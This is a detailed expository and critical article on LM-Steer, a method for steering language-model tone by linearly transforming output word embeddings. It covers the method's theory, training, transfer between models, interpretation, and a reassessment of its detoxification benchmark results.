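# LM-Steer: steering language models by linearly transforming output word embeddings

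## Output word embeddings and the method proposed in 2023

LM-Steer is a method for changing the tone of a language model's text, for instance to make it less insulting or more cheerful. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and learns one square matrix, which transforms the vectors that the model uses to score each possible next word. A first version appeared in May 2023. A year later, Han, Xu and colleagues (2024) gave the method its present name and its fullest description in *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models*.

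### How a language model scores the next token

A GPT-style language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. GPT-2, the OpenAI model family used in the main tests of LM-Steer, has 50,257. At each step, the model's last layer computes a list of numbers, called the context vector c, from the text so far. The model also stores a vector of the same length for each token, called the token's output word embedding, e. Pretraining, the initial phase in which the model learns to predict ordinary text, sets the embeddings along with the other weights.

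A token's score, its logit, is the dot product cᵀe: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. For a token v,

P(v | c) = exp(cᵀe_v) / Σ_u exp(cᵀe_u)

where the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. The exponential makes each term positive, and the division makes the probabilities add up to one. The program draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and starts again. Only differences between logits matter here, since adding the same amount to all of them leaves every probability where it was.

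The slides for the conference talk *LM-Steer* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describe the logit as a measure of similarity between context and token. The direction of the context vector c determines which tokens get high logits, and its length determines how far the probability concentrates on them. In a toy model, the text so far is "My life is" and the vocabulary has three tokens, with the embeddings (1, 1) for "brilliant", (1, 0) for "okay" and (1, −1) for "boring". If c is (0, 1), the logits are 1, 0 and −1, and the probabilities are about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Doubling the length of c to (0, 2) raises the probability of "brilliant" to about 0.867 and lowers the other two to about 0.117 and 0.016. If c is (2, 0), each token has a logit of 2 and a probability of one third.

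Real embeddings are much longer, but still too short to give every token its own direction. In GPT-2 Large, they have 1,280 entries for 50,257 tokens, so the embeddings of different tokens have to overlap, and tokens that appear in similar contexts tend to get similar embeddings. LM-Steer depends on this similarity, because a change that raises the score of "brilliant" in some context will usually also raise the scores of words with similar embeddings, including words that never occurred in the texts used to learn the change.

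### What control of generated text cost in 2023

Language models trained on web text reproduce its insults and stereotypes, and much of the work on controlling these models aimed to prevent this. Han and colleagues also had in mind marketing copy with a chosen emotional tone and chatbots adapted to their users.

The most direct way to get such control was to continue training the model on text of the desired kind. This meant adjusting hundreds of millions of weights or more for each new style and storing a separate copy of the model each time. LoRA, which trains only small corrections to the weight matrices, requires far fewer resources, but in the authors' view it still doesn't provide flexible control or produce anything that carries over to another model.

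The alternative was to leave the model unchanged and use a second model, a classifier, to score the text for toxicity or sentiment and steer each step of generation accordingly. This requires a suitable classifier and can be very slow. PPLM, a well-known example, uses the classifier's gradients to revise the model's internal vectors during generation, and Han and colleagues measured its decoding time at 270 times that of the unassisted model. The ratio was about 24 for MuCoLa, which treats generation as an optimisation problem over classifier scores, and about two and three respectively for DExperts and GeDi, which are lighter guided methods. For LM-Steer it was 1.24. Prompting the model for a different tone is simpler, but it works only with models that follow instructions well, which GPT-2 did not.

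### The steer matrix

LM-Steer replaces every output word embedding e with

e′ = e + εWe = (I + εW)e

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. W is the steer matrix, with as many rows and columns as the embedding has entries, and ε is the steering value, a single number that the user sets. Putting e′ into the dot product gives the new logit:

cᵀe′ = cᵀe + ε cᵀWe

Each token keeps its original score and gains ε times cᵀWe. Changing the sign of ε reverses the direction of steering, and setting ε to zero restores the original model exactly. The term cᵀWe is a sum over all pairs i and j, where each term is the product of entry i of the context vector c, the number in row i and column j of W, and entry j of the token's embedding e. Each number in W therefore links one feature of the context to one feature of the candidate token.

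In the toy model, let W be a two-by-two matrix with a 1 in the top right corner and zeros elsewhere, and let ε be 0.5. This adds half the product of the context's first entry and the token embedding's second entry to the token's score. The embedding's second entry is 1 for "brilliant", 0 for "okay" and −1 for "boring", so it roughly measures enthusiasm.

With c = (2, 0), steering changes the three logits from 2 each to 3, 2 and 1, and the probabilities from one third each to about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Setting ε to −0.5 swaps the highest and lowest probabilities, so "boring" gets 0.665. With c = (0, 1), the probabilities don't change, because the first entry of the context is zero and every token's logit gains zero. With c = (−2, 0), the same matrix and the same positive ε favour "boring", because the product changes sign.

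The size and even the direction of W's effect on a given word therefore depend on the preceding text. A soft blacklist, by contrast, adds a learned offset to each token's logit that is the same in every context. The example also shows that a positive ε does not by itself guarantee more positive words. Whether it has the intended effect in the contexts that arise depends on the W learned in training.

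### Training

The training data are two sets of texts, one labelled positive and the other negative. The positive texts are non-toxic comments for detoxification and favourable film reviews for sentiment. The model stays frozen, and W starts as small random numbers (mean zero, variance 0.001), so the steered model is almost identical to the original at first.

The procedure then takes a batch of positive texts, sets the steering value to +ε0, where ε0 is 0.001, and computes the probability that the steered model gives to each token. It adjusts W to raise those probabilities, which is ordinary maximum likelihood training. For negative texts, it adjusts the same W in the same way, but with the steering value at −ε0, so that W is subtracted instead of added. If no negative texts are available, W can be trained on positive texts alone.

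The size of each adjustment follows from the softmax formula. If the next token in a training text is v, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to W is

ε c (e_v − ē)ᵀ

where ē is the average of all the embeddings, weighted by the probabilities that the steered model currently assigns. A token that the model already expected barely moves W, because e_v is then close to ē. A surprising one moves it more, and ties the features of that context to the features that set the token apart from what the model expected. For negative texts ε has the opposite sign and the adjustment reverses, so habits of wording that the two sets share tend to cancel.

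Han and colleagues added a second matrix, apparently because the features shared by the positive and negative texts do not cancel well enough with only one. Whatever their tone, online comments and film reviews are shorter and more informal than general web text and cover fewer subjects. A matrix that is added for one set and subtracted for the other cannot represent a shift that both sets have in common. The second matrix, called a "dummy", represents this shared shift. Training uses W + D for positive texts and −W + D for negative ones, where W is the steer matrix and D is the dummy. If A is the correction that best fits the positive texts and B the one that best fits the negative texts, then W = (A − B)/2 and D = (A + B)/2. W therefore captures the contrast between the two sets, and D captures what distinguishes both from the pretraining text.

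Training uses Adam, a standard optimiser that scales each parameter's step by its recent gradients, with a learning rate of 0.01. It runs for 1,000 steps, and one Tesla V100 graphics card with 16 GB of memory was enough for the experiments. The authors call the value of ε0 arbitrary, since a matrix ten times larger with a steering value ten times smaller gives exactly the same model. But with a much larger or smaller ε0 and the same optimiser settings, training would probably produce a different model, because Adam moves a parameter by at most roughly the learning rate per step. Over 1,000 steps, an entry of W can therefore move by about 10, which at ε0 changes the matrix I + εW by about 0.01.

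For GPT-2 Large, W has 1,280 × 1,280 entries, or about 1.6 million. That is 0.2% of the model's 762 million parameters, and twice as much with the dummy matrix. (The paper's table of parameter counts lists 1.6 million, while its appendix lists 3 million, which includes the dummy matrix.) The number depends only on the length of the embeddings, not the size of the vocabulary. Training the embeddings themselves would mean adjusting 50,257 × 1,280 numbers, or about 64 million. In the larger Llama-2-7B, whose embeddings have 4,096 entries, a steer matrix has about 16.8 million parameters, about 0.25% of the model's total.

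### The same edit, made on the context vector

The formula describes a change to every embedding in the vocabulary, but nobody has to carry it out that way. A matrix between two vectors can act on either of them:

cᵀ(I + εW)e = ((I + εWᵀ)c)ᵀe

where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged. Transforming all the embeddings therefore gives the same logits as leaving them alone and transforming the context vector once, to c′ = (I + εWᵀ)c. In the toy model, c = (2, 0) becomes c′ = (2, 1), and its dot products with the three original embeddings are again 3, 2 and 1.

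Han and colleagues implement LM-Steer in this second form. Their code wraps the model's output layer, intercepts the context vector, multiplies it and passes the result on. One reason is speed. For GPT-2 Large, this takes about 1.6 million multiplications per token, while transforming the whole vocabulary would take about 82 billion. One could transform the vocabulary once and store the result, but it would work for only one steering value. Many models, including GPT-2, also use the same embedding table to encode input tokens and to score possible next tokens. Overwriting that table would change how the model processes its prompt, which LM-Steer is not meant to do.

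The implementation appendix gives the edit as c′ = c + εWc, without the transpose. With the toy matrix, this formula would leave c = (2, 0) unchanged and the three words tied. The slip is harmless as long as the same code is used for training and generation, because training then produces the transposed matrix. Anyone who moves a trained matrix between programs needs to know which convention each one follows.

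LM-Steer is therefore also a linear edit of the model's last hidden state, which makes it similar to activation steering, the practice of changing a model's internal vectors while it runs. Activation steering usually adds a fixed vector at some chosen layer. LM-Steer instead adds εWᵀc, which varies with the context, and adds it after the last layer, so for any given text every layer produces the same output as it would without steering. The change at one step affects later steps only through the word chosen. This fits the authors' stated limitation that the method suits conditions to do with wording and is less able to handle syntax or persuasion by reasoning. LM-Steer also needs access to the embeddings or the context vector, so it can't be used on models available only through an interface that returns text.

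### From LM-Switch to LM-Steer

The May 2023 version called the method LM-Switch, W a "switch matrix" and ε a "switch value". The formula, dummy matrix and optimiser settings were the same. That version presented LM-Switch mainly as a lightweight tool that needed little computation to condition a language model on a desired attribute, and supported it with a theoretical argument based on hidden Markov models.

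By 2024 the emphasis had moved to the embeddings. The published paper opens with the question of what role output word embeddings play in generation, and presents LM-Steer as a discovery about them, namely that steers already exist in models of all sizes and training uncovers them. Han and colleagues spend the first part of their slides on earlier studies of what word vectors encode, such as analogies between pairs of words and a gender axis running from "he" to "she", before introducing the method. The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at ACL 2024, the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

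The new framing is a stronger claim than the old one, and the algebra does not settle whether it is justified. The same W can act on the context vector with identical results, so "word embeddings are steers" and "the last hidden state is a steer" describe the same operation. The method needs some linear map between the context vector and the word embeddings, learned from labelled texts, to shift the tone of the output without spoiling it. Whether one does is an empirical question, and the answer would be worth knowing under either framing.

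## The theory, and how a learned matrix is scaled, combined, transferred and read

Han, Xu and colleagues (2023) argued from theory in *LM-Switch* that such a linear map should exist. They made the argument for hidden Markov models, an older and simpler kind of text generator, then applied the conclusion to neural language models.

### A theorem about hidden Markov models

A hidden Markov model produces text by moving between states that the reader never sees. At each step it emits a word and then moves to the next state, both with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Another set of probabilities determines the starting state.

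A language model can reproduce such a generator exactly if its context vector c encodes the probability of each hidden state given the text so far, and each word's embedding e encodes the probability of that word in each state. The dot product cᵀe is then the word's probability rather than a logit, so no softmax is applied.

In the theorem, the "condition" of a text, such as its tone, is part of the generator's starting distribution. If two generators differ only in that part, then under certain assumptions a single matrix W can turn a language model that reproduces the first generator into one that reproduces the second. W does this when every embedding e is replaced with We and the resulting scores are rescaled to add up to one.

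A small example shows how one fixed matrix can be enough. Suppose there are two states, friendly and hostile, and the generator never leaves the one it starts in. The friendly state emits "great", "fine" and "awful" with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the hostile state with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If both starts are equally likely, c is (0.5, 0.5) and the first word is "great" with probability 0.35. To imitate a generator that starts out friendly 90% of the time, the matrix multiplies the first entry of every embedding by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and the second by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. This changes the embedding of "great" from (0.6, 0.1) to (1.08, 0.02) and raises the word's probability to 0.55, which matches the generator being imitated.

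The same matrix works for the second word. After "great", the original context vector is about (0.857, 0.143), because that word makes the friendly state more likely. With the transformed embeddings, the three words score 0.929, 0.471 and 0.171. Dividing each score by their sum gives 0.591, 0.300 and 0.109, the same probabilities that the mostly friendly generator gives after "great".

The general proof has the same structure. Each state gets a vector with some coordinates for meaning and others for the condition. The matrix leaves the meaning coordinates unchanged and multiplies each condition coordinate by the ratio of its new starting value to its old one, so the old values must be nonzero. Han and colleagues show that this rescaling commutes with both parts of a step, the move to the next state and the update for the word just emitted. Rescaling the embeddings at the end of a text is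 therefore equivalent to rescaling the starting distribution.

### How far the assumptions are from real models

The rescaling commutes only because the theory assumes that condition and meaning are separate. Transitions must not mix condition coordinates with meaning coordinates. The product of a condition coordinate and any two coordinates, summed over all states, must also be zero unless all three are the same coordinate. In effect, these assumptions mean that a text's topic can't affect how hostile it is. This doesn't hold for real text, where arguments about politics attract more insults than recipes do.

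The theorem holds only for hidden Markov models that meet all these requirements, and the proof does not establish whether GPT-2 resembles one. The construction also needs at least as many embedding dimensions as hidden states, so a model the size of GPT-2 Large could match a hidden Markov model with at most 1,280 states.

The missing softmax seems to me the more serious gap, because the theorem's matrix acts on probabilities while the steer matrix acts on logits. In the example above, a softmax model would have to widen the gap between the logits of "great" and "awful" by 1.30 for the first word, but by only 0.56 for the second, when the tone is already clear. LM-Steer can produce offsets that vary with context, but the theorem doesn't imply that the variation needed has the form cᵀWe. The theorem is little more than a reason to try a linear map. Han and colleagues end their conference slides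 with a call for "a better theoretical framework for LMs".

### Why a matrix and not a list of offsets

If the aim is only to change which words a model prefers, a soft blacklist, with its fixed offset for each token, might do. Adding a fixed vector b to the context vector produces such offsets, because

(c + b)ᵀe = cᵀe + bᵀe

and the last term does not contain c. Activation steering with a fixed vector therefore reduces to a soft blacklist if it acts directly on the context vector. (At an earlier layer, the remaining layers process the added vector together with the text, and the offsets can vary.) LM-Steer's extra term, εcᵀWe, does contain c.

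The formula doesn't determine how much of this freedom a trained W uses. If all context vectors share a component m, then W adds the same term, εmᵀWe, to a token's logit in every context, which is a soft blacklist again. Only the remainder of the shift depends on the context.

In the appendix of their 2024 paper, Han and colleagues give two theoretical arguments for the matrix. One is a proof of "universality", meaning that linear maps on embeddings can represent changes of text distribution in general. The proof relies on context vectors and embeddings chosen to suit the change, but pretraining has already fixed both in GPT-2. In any one context, LM-Steer can then add only offsets of the form aᵀe, where a = εWᵀc has 1,280 entries, too few to set 50,257 offsets independently. The same W must also be used in every other context.

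The other argument is a counterexample to the soft blacklist. One source of text produces only "AB", and another produces "AB" or "BA". Suppose the second produces each with equal probability, and we want to turn it into the first. If offsets act directly on probabilities, A needs an offset of +0.5 at the first position, to go from 0.5 to 1. After A, the same offset raises the probability of another A from 0 to 0.5 when it should stay at 0, so no fixed offset works at both positions.

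Under softmax the difficulty nearly disappears. Suppose the model is undecided at the first position, but prefers B after A, and A after B, by 20 logits. A fixed offset of 10 logits in favour of A makes A the first token with probability 0.99995. After A, B still leads by 10 logits, so its probability is also 0.99995. The soft blacklist never reaches the target exactly, but no softmax model with finite logits can. The counterexample is valid for the linear probabilities in the theorem, but matters little for the models LM-Steer was made for.

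### Scaling and combining steer matrices

Doubling ε exactly doubles every logit offset, and using ε₁W₁ + ε₂W₂ as the edit exactly adds the offsets of the two matrices. The resulting texts don't necessarily change in proportion, because softmax is not linear and each sampled word alters the context for the next.

The 2023 preprint tried to close this gap with two bounds. Write P(ε, W) for the steered model's distribution over whole texts, P for the original distribution, and ‖·‖ for the sum of absolute differences over all possible texts. The first bound concerns scaling by a factor k:

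‖P(kε, W) − [(1 − k)P + kP(ε, W)]‖ ≤ 2|k(1 − k)| ε²L²λ(e^λ − 1)

The second concerns adding two matrices:

‖P(ε, W₁ + W₂) − [P(ε, W₁) + P(ε, W₂) − P]‖ ≤ 10εdL²D²

Here L is the number of tokens in the text, as the products in the proofs show, d is the dimension of the embeddings, and D is an upper limit on the norm of the matrices. The preprint defines λ as the largest eigenvalue of W, but the proof needs the largest singular value, which is the greatest factor by which W can stretch a vector. For example, the toy matrix with a single 1 in its top right corner has only zero eigenvalues, yet it changes the probabilities.

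With ε = 0.001, d = 1,280 and texts of L = 20 tokens, the length used in the main tests, the bound for combining is 5,120 × D². The left-hand side can never exceed 4, so the bound is informative only if D is below about 0.03. Before training, a random matrix with the size and variance that Han and colleagues use stretches some vectors by a factor of about 2.3, which makes the bound roughly 26,000.

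The bound for scaling is better. Halfway between no steering and ε0, it is 0.0002 × λ(e^λ − 1), or about 0.0003 for λ = 1. The largest possible difference is 2, so the bound becomes useless once λ passes about 7, but training can move even a single entry of W by about 10.

Both bounds also assume that context vectors and embeddings have a length of at most 1. Taken literally, this limits the original logits to between −1 and 1, so no token could be more than about 7.4 times as likely as any other, which is not true of any useful language model.

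A loose bound doesn't show that combining fails. For small enough steering values, the true error shrinks with the square of ε, which is faster than the second bound suggests. The 2024 version drops both theorems but still states that LM-Steer "maintains a linearity guarantee". This is true of the logits but unproven for the text, so the evidence for smooth control comes from experiments.

For sentiment, Han and colleagues varied the steering value from −5ε0 to 5ε0 and plotted a classifier's scores for the generated texts. The scores shifted gradually from negative to positive. For toxicity, they show seven continuations of the word "What" at values over the same range. The two most toxic settings produce two insulting words each, the next produces one mildly hostile phrase, and the other four produce no insulting or hostile language. The subject also changes, from car engines at zero to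 Netflix at 5ε0, so the steering value doesn't control tone alone in this example.

The numerical results, measured by maximum toxicity and perplexity, are less even than the word "linear" suggests. Maximum toxicity is the highest toxicity score, between 0 and 1, among 25 continuations of a prompt, averaged over prompts. Perplexity measures how poorly a reference model predicts a text, and lower values usually indicate more fluent text.

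In the 2023 preprint, maximum toxicity fell from 0.527 without steering to 0.322 at ε0. It then fell to 0.293, 0.268 and 0.246 at 2ε0, 3ε0 and 4ε0, and was 0.249 at 5ε0. The drop from no steering to ε0 was larger than the total drop from ε0 to 5ε0. Perplexity fell from 25.45 without steering to 22.42 at ε0, and rose to 28.26 at 5ε0.

On the development set used to choose the steering value in the 2024 paper, maximum toxicity was still 0.542 at ε0 and reached 0.306 only at 8ε0, while perplexity rose from 24.20 to 31.32. Different prompts may explain part of the disagreement between the two sets of results. In both, stronger steering lowers toxicity but somewhat reduces fluency, and a user can't predict the size of the effect in one setting from the results in another.

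To test whether matrices can be combined, Han and colleagues added a sentiment matrix and a detoxification matrix, varying the first from −5ε0 to 5ε0 and the second from 0 to 5ε0. Both had an effect across the grid, but they were not independent controls, because steering towards negative sentiment also made the text more toxic. This effect, described in the slides as an "interesting entanglement", is unsurprising, since insults are negative and two matrices learned from separate datasets will both act on the words that the datasets share.

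### Moving a matrix to another model

A steer matrix trained on GPT-2 Large has 1,280 rows and columns, so it doesn't fit a model with embeddings of a different length. Even if the lengths match, entry 5 of a vector in one model has no reason to correspond to entry 5 in another. Han and colleagues therefore look for a matrix H that translates the target model's vectors into those of the source model. If e′ and c′ belong to the target, and e ≈ He′ and c ≈ Hc′, then

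cᵀWe ≈ (Hc′)ᵀW(He′) = c′ᵀ(HᵀWH)e′

and HᵀWH is a steer matrix of the right size for the target.

The 2024 abstract calls this an "explicit form calculation", which is true of the last step, but H has to be learned. Training starts from a random H and adjusts it for 5,000 steps, five times as many as for W, so that it maps one model's embeddings onto the other's for 4,000 common words that both vocabularies contain. Fitting H requires no labelled text, and the same H can transfer any number of steer matrices.

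The fit is only approximate, and large steering values made generation unstable, so Han and colleagues reduced the steering value to 0.5ε0, a tenth of the usual one. With a matrix from GPT-2 Large, maximum toxicity was 0.307 for the smallest GPT-2 and 0.308 for GPT-2 Medium. Matrices trained directly on those models reached 0.296 and 0.215, so the transferred matrix did almost as well on the first model but much worse on the second. Toxicity also fell in GPT-2 XL and in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters from another developer. Han and colleagues write that the ability transfers "partially", and in their slides they put it at about half.

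One weakness is that the derivation uses the same H for the context vector c and the word embedding e, although H is fitted only to embeddings. If e = He′, the two models give the same logits only when cᵀHe′ = c′ᵀe′, which requires c′ = Hᵀc. The derivation assumes c = Hc′ instead. The two agree only if HᵀH is the identity, meaning that H preserves lengths and angles as a rotation does, and the fitting procedure does not enforce this.

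*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (2026), a later paper on activation steering, makes the same distinction. It uses one rule to carry a steering direction between models and another to carry a probe, a vector that turns a hidden state into a score. The two rules are the same when the map between the models is orthogonal, meaning a rotation or reflection. LM-Steer needs both kinds of transfer because W reads a feature of the context and adds to the scores of certain words, so an orthogonal H might work better than an unconstrained one. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) gives this some support. It found that concept vectors in different language and vision models agree approximately up to a rotation, and it used such maps to transfer steering directions.

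A further problem with GPT-J is that its vectors have 4,096 entries, so each row of H has 4,096 unknowns, with only 4,000 words to determine them. Such an H can match the chosen words almost perfectly and still be wrong about the rest of the vocabulary. More words were available, since GPT-J uses the same tokenizer as GPT-2, according to Hugging Face's model card, *GPT-J 6B*.

All the tested pairs shared a tokenizer. Transfer between models with different tokenizers would have to rely on the tokens their vocabularies share, and the published results don't cover it. The project page's claim, "Train once, apply across different model architectures with minimal adaptation," is broader than the evidence, which supports partial transfer within the GPT-2 family and to one larger model with the same vocabulary.

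Later work supports the underlying idea better than this test does. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fitted a linear map between the output embeddings of two models by least squares and used it to transfer activation-steering vectors. Vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters steered the 8-billion-parameter model, and transfers between GPT-2 models also worked. Most transferred vectors had effects similar to those of the originals. The models were again from the same family, and transferring a single vector avoids the problem of mapping contexts and words with one H.

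### Reading the matrix

A table of 1.6 million numbers is not readable as it stands. Han and colleagues break it down with a singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts in order of size. The steering term becomes

εcᵀWe = ε Σᵢ σᵢ (cᵀuᵢ)(vᵢᵀe)

Each part pairs a direction uᵢ, which measures some feature of the context, with a direction vᵢ, which measures some feature of the candidate word. σᵢ is the strength of the pairing. To see what a detoxification matrix had learned, the researchers listed the 20 tokens with the highest dot products and the 20 with the lowest for each of the first nine word directions.

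The decomposition doesn't determine which end of a direction is the toxic one. The LM-Steer paper therefore scores both groups with Perspective API, an automatic toxicity scorer, and keeps the group with the higher score. It discards three of the nine directions because the scorer did not recognise their tokens as English, and removes word endings from the remaining lists. The first two lists are mostly insults to intelligence or character. Another contains curses, and another words for lies and manipulation. Two are harder to label. One includes "shadows", "winds" and "Whites", and the other includes "disabled", "bombed" and "Republicans".

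Choosing the more toxic of two groups makes any list look more toxic, and a comparison with random directions would show by how much. I doubt that this selection explains the first lists, because a random direction would rarely have a dozen near-synonyms for "fool" at either end. The weaker lists include words such as "Whites" and "Republicans", which are not insults but probably occur often in hostile comments. W seems to have learned that association along with the abuse.

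The lists also use only vᵢ from each pair, so they show which words W affects in the same way but not whether it makes them more or less likely in a given context. That depends on the sign of cᵀuᵢ.

Han and colleagues also use a trained matrix to find the passages in a text that are most typical of a style. For each token, they compare its log-probability under the original model with that under the steered one. They then search for a set number of spans, each up to a maximum length, whose differences have the largest total. This takes little compute because LM-Steer changes nothing before the output layer, so a single pass through the network gives the context vectors for both models.

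The LM-Steer paper illustrates the method with five toxic sentences, using a matrix trained for detoxification to highlight the offending words. Unlike the word lists, the highlighting takes context into account, so it can in principle treat the same word differently in an insult and in a quotation. But it still inherits the associations in W, so it could also mark a neutral mention of a group that hostile comments often name.

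## Tests on toxicity, sentiment and political stance, 2023 to 2024

Han and colleagues tested LM-Steer mainly on sentiment and on detoxification, which means making a model less likely to write insulting, obscene or hateful text. Most of the experiments used GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019, and the largest model they tried was Llama-2-7B, so the results describe small models of that period. They took most of the experimental design from *DExperts* (2021), in which Liu, Sap and colleagues tested their own method of the same name.

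### The detoxification test

The training texts are online comments from a public competition run by Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. Several people had rated each comment. Liu and colleagues counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters did and as non-toxic if none did. This gave them about 160,000 toxic and 1.4 million non-toxic comments.

The test prompts are 10,000 non-toxic openings of web sentences from the RealToxicityPrompts dataset. The test therefore measures how often a model produces toxic text after a harmless opening. For each prompt, the model generates 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, with LM-Steer set to 5ε0. Jigsaw's Perspective API then scores each continuation for toxicity. Han and colleagues report maximum toxicity and toxicity probability, which is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores above 0.5. Both measures depend on the most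 toxic of the 25 continuations, so they can be high even for a model whose typical continuation is harmless.

Besides the soft blacklist, the main rivals were:

- DExperts, which trains one copy of GPT-2 on non-toxic comments and another on toxic ones, and adds a multiple of the difference between their logits to the main model's logits.
- GeDi, which uses a language model trained on labelled text to estimate, by Bayes' rule, how each possible next token would affect the odds that the text is toxic.
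- PPLM, the slow method guided by a classifier's gradients.
- DAPT, which continues training the whole model on the 2% of a web corpus that Perspective API rated least toxic.
- MuCoLa, which Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov (2022) introduced in *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models*. It starts from random embeddings for the entire continuation and revises them together, in up to 250 steps, to satisfy both the language model and a classifier.
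- LoRA, with about 18 million trained parameters in this case.

| Method | Maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, no steering | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.45 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 0.518 | 32.58 |
| DAPT | 0.428 | 0.360 | 31.21 |
| LoRA | 0.365 | 0.210 | 21.11 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60.03 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.41 |
| MuCoLa | 0.308 | 0.088 | 29.92 |
| Full embedding tuning | 0.289 | 0.095 | 20.41 |
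| Soft blacklist | 0.270 | 0.154 | 18.28 |
| LM-Steer | 0.249 | 0.089 | 28.26 |

LM-Steer has the lowest maximum toxicity here. The 2024 paper claims a lead of more than six percentage points, which holds only against the version of DExperts in the table. A version of DExperts with smaller experts scored 0.302, and MuCoLa scored 0.308. The paper also claims the best toxicity probability, but MuCoLa's is 0.001 lower than LM-Steer's. LM-Steer on GPT-2 Medium had a lower toxicity probability than both, at 0.059.

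The closest competitor is the soft blacklist, which Han and colleagues added in 2024. It lowers maximum toxicity by 0.257, against 0.278 for LM-Steer, so a fixed offset for each token achieves about 92% of the reduction. LM-Steer has a larger lead on toxicity probability, but the soft blacklist has much lower perplexity. Weaker steering does not close the perplexity gap. At 3ε0 in the 2023 preprint, LM-Steer had a maximum toxicity of 0.268, almost the same as the soft blacklist's, and a perplexity of 24.48. Low perplexity can also come from bland or repetitive text, and the soft blacklist's continuations were slightly less varied. Still, these results provide little evidence for Han and colleagues' argument that a blacklist must damage text quality.

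Full embedding tuning adjusts every number in GPT-2 Large's embedding table, about 40 times as many as a steer matrix contains, but did worse than LM-Steer on maximum toxicity. Han and colleagues suspect that it makes the model forget what it learned in pretraining, because GPT-2 also uses these embeddings to represent its input. The tuned model's perplexity of 20.41 is little evidence of such forgetting. Han and colleagues used the same training settings as for LM-Steer, which may not suit a table of that size.

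LoRA's maximum toxicity hardly depended on its size, staying between 0.351 and 0.365 at four settings. Its training data may matter more. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-2 Large still scored 0.485 after training on non-toxic comments alone, so toxic examples to steer away from seem important. It is unclear from the description of the LoRA experiment whether LoRA was trained with any. Using LoRA and LM-Steer together gave a maximum toxicity of 0.258 and a perplexity of 41.78, both worse than LM-Steer alone.

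### Scores from different years

The figures for GPT-2, PPLM, DAPT, GeDi and DExperts are identical to those Liu and colleagues published in 2021. Han and colleagues evidently copied them instead of rerunning the methods, and this weakens several of the comparisons.

Differences in model size complicate the comparison. The "backbone size" column in the 2024 table ranges from 117 million parameters for unsteered GPT-2 to 1.5 billion for GeDi, and it lists three sizes for DExperts. But Liu and colleagues steered GPT-2 Large in all three cases and varied only the size of the experts. Their unsteered model was also GPT-2 Large. The comparison with DExperts is therefore fairer than the column suggests, but there are no unsteered results for the two smaller GPT-2 models on which LM-Steer was tested.

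Perplexity is harder to compare. The preprint described LM-Steer's as the second lowest, which was true in 2023, when only unsteered GPT-2 scored lower. The published paper repeats the claim, but its table adds LoRA and the soft blacklist, which also score lower. LM-Steer is therefore fourth, or fifth counting full embedding tuning, which is in an appendix. This ranking mixes perplexities computed with two different models. Liu and colleagues used GPT-2 XL, whereas Han and colleagues report using GPT-2 Large, which also generated most of the texts. A model usually assigns lower perplexity to its own text than another model does, so the newer figures are probably lower than GPT-2 XL would have given. Han and colleagues ran LoRA, the soft blacklist and full embedding tuning themselves, so these three should share a reference model with LM-Steer, and all three have lower perplexity.

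The toxicity scores have a similar weakness, because Jigsaw has retrained Perspective API without always telling its users. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored old texts and usually got lower toxicity. For UDDIA, a detoxification method published only months earlier, maximum toxicity fell from 0.332 to 0.236 for the same texts. This 0.096 drop exceeds LM-Steer's 0.065 lead over DExperts. Liu and colleagues had their texts scored by 2021, while LM-Steer's scores first appeared in 2023, so a change in the scorer could account for some or all of the lead. It may also explain why toxicity in the 2023 sweep fell most between no steering and ε0, since the unsteered figure was one of the copied figures.

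Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring any older texts that have been released. Liu and colleagues had released their DExperts texts, so Han and colleagues could easily have rescored them and compared LM-Steer with DExperts on equal terms.

The LM-Steer paper may have the same problem. Its appendix on LoRA gives LM-Steer a maximum toxicity of 0.238 and a toxicity probability of 0.078, while the main table gives 0.249 and 0.089. Perplexity and diversity are the same in both. Scoring the same texts with a later version of Perspective API would produce this pattern, but the paper does not explain the difference.

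The test is also somewhat circular. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) criticises research that uses Perspective API both to label the training data and to grade the result. DAPT fits that description. LM-Steer learned from human labels, but Jigsaw supplied both the comments and the scorer, so the method probably learned much the same idea of toxicity that the scorer applies. Perspective API's known faults include scoring African-American English and reclaimed slurs too high and often missing hostility that contains no offensive words. A method that avoids offensive words will therefore get a better score from Perspective API than it would from a careful reader.

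The test can be rerun with the original scorer only until 31 December 2026, when the service closes, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped handling requests for access in February. Hartmann and colleagues have archived the service's scores for 5.9 million existing snippets of text, but the archive can't be used to score new continuations. After the closure, a fair comparison will require rescoring every method with a different classifier.

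### Other models and smaller training sets

For GPT-J, Han and colleagues report results with and without steering under the same set-up, so the comparison doesn't rely on copied baselines. Maximum toxicity fell from 0.364 to 0.265 and toxicity probability from 0.229 to 0.124, while perplexity barely changed (18.70 and 18.26). This is the paper's cleanest evidence that LM-Steer reduces toxicity. The relative reduction in maximum toxicity is 27%, about half the 53% calculated from the main table for GPT-2 Large.

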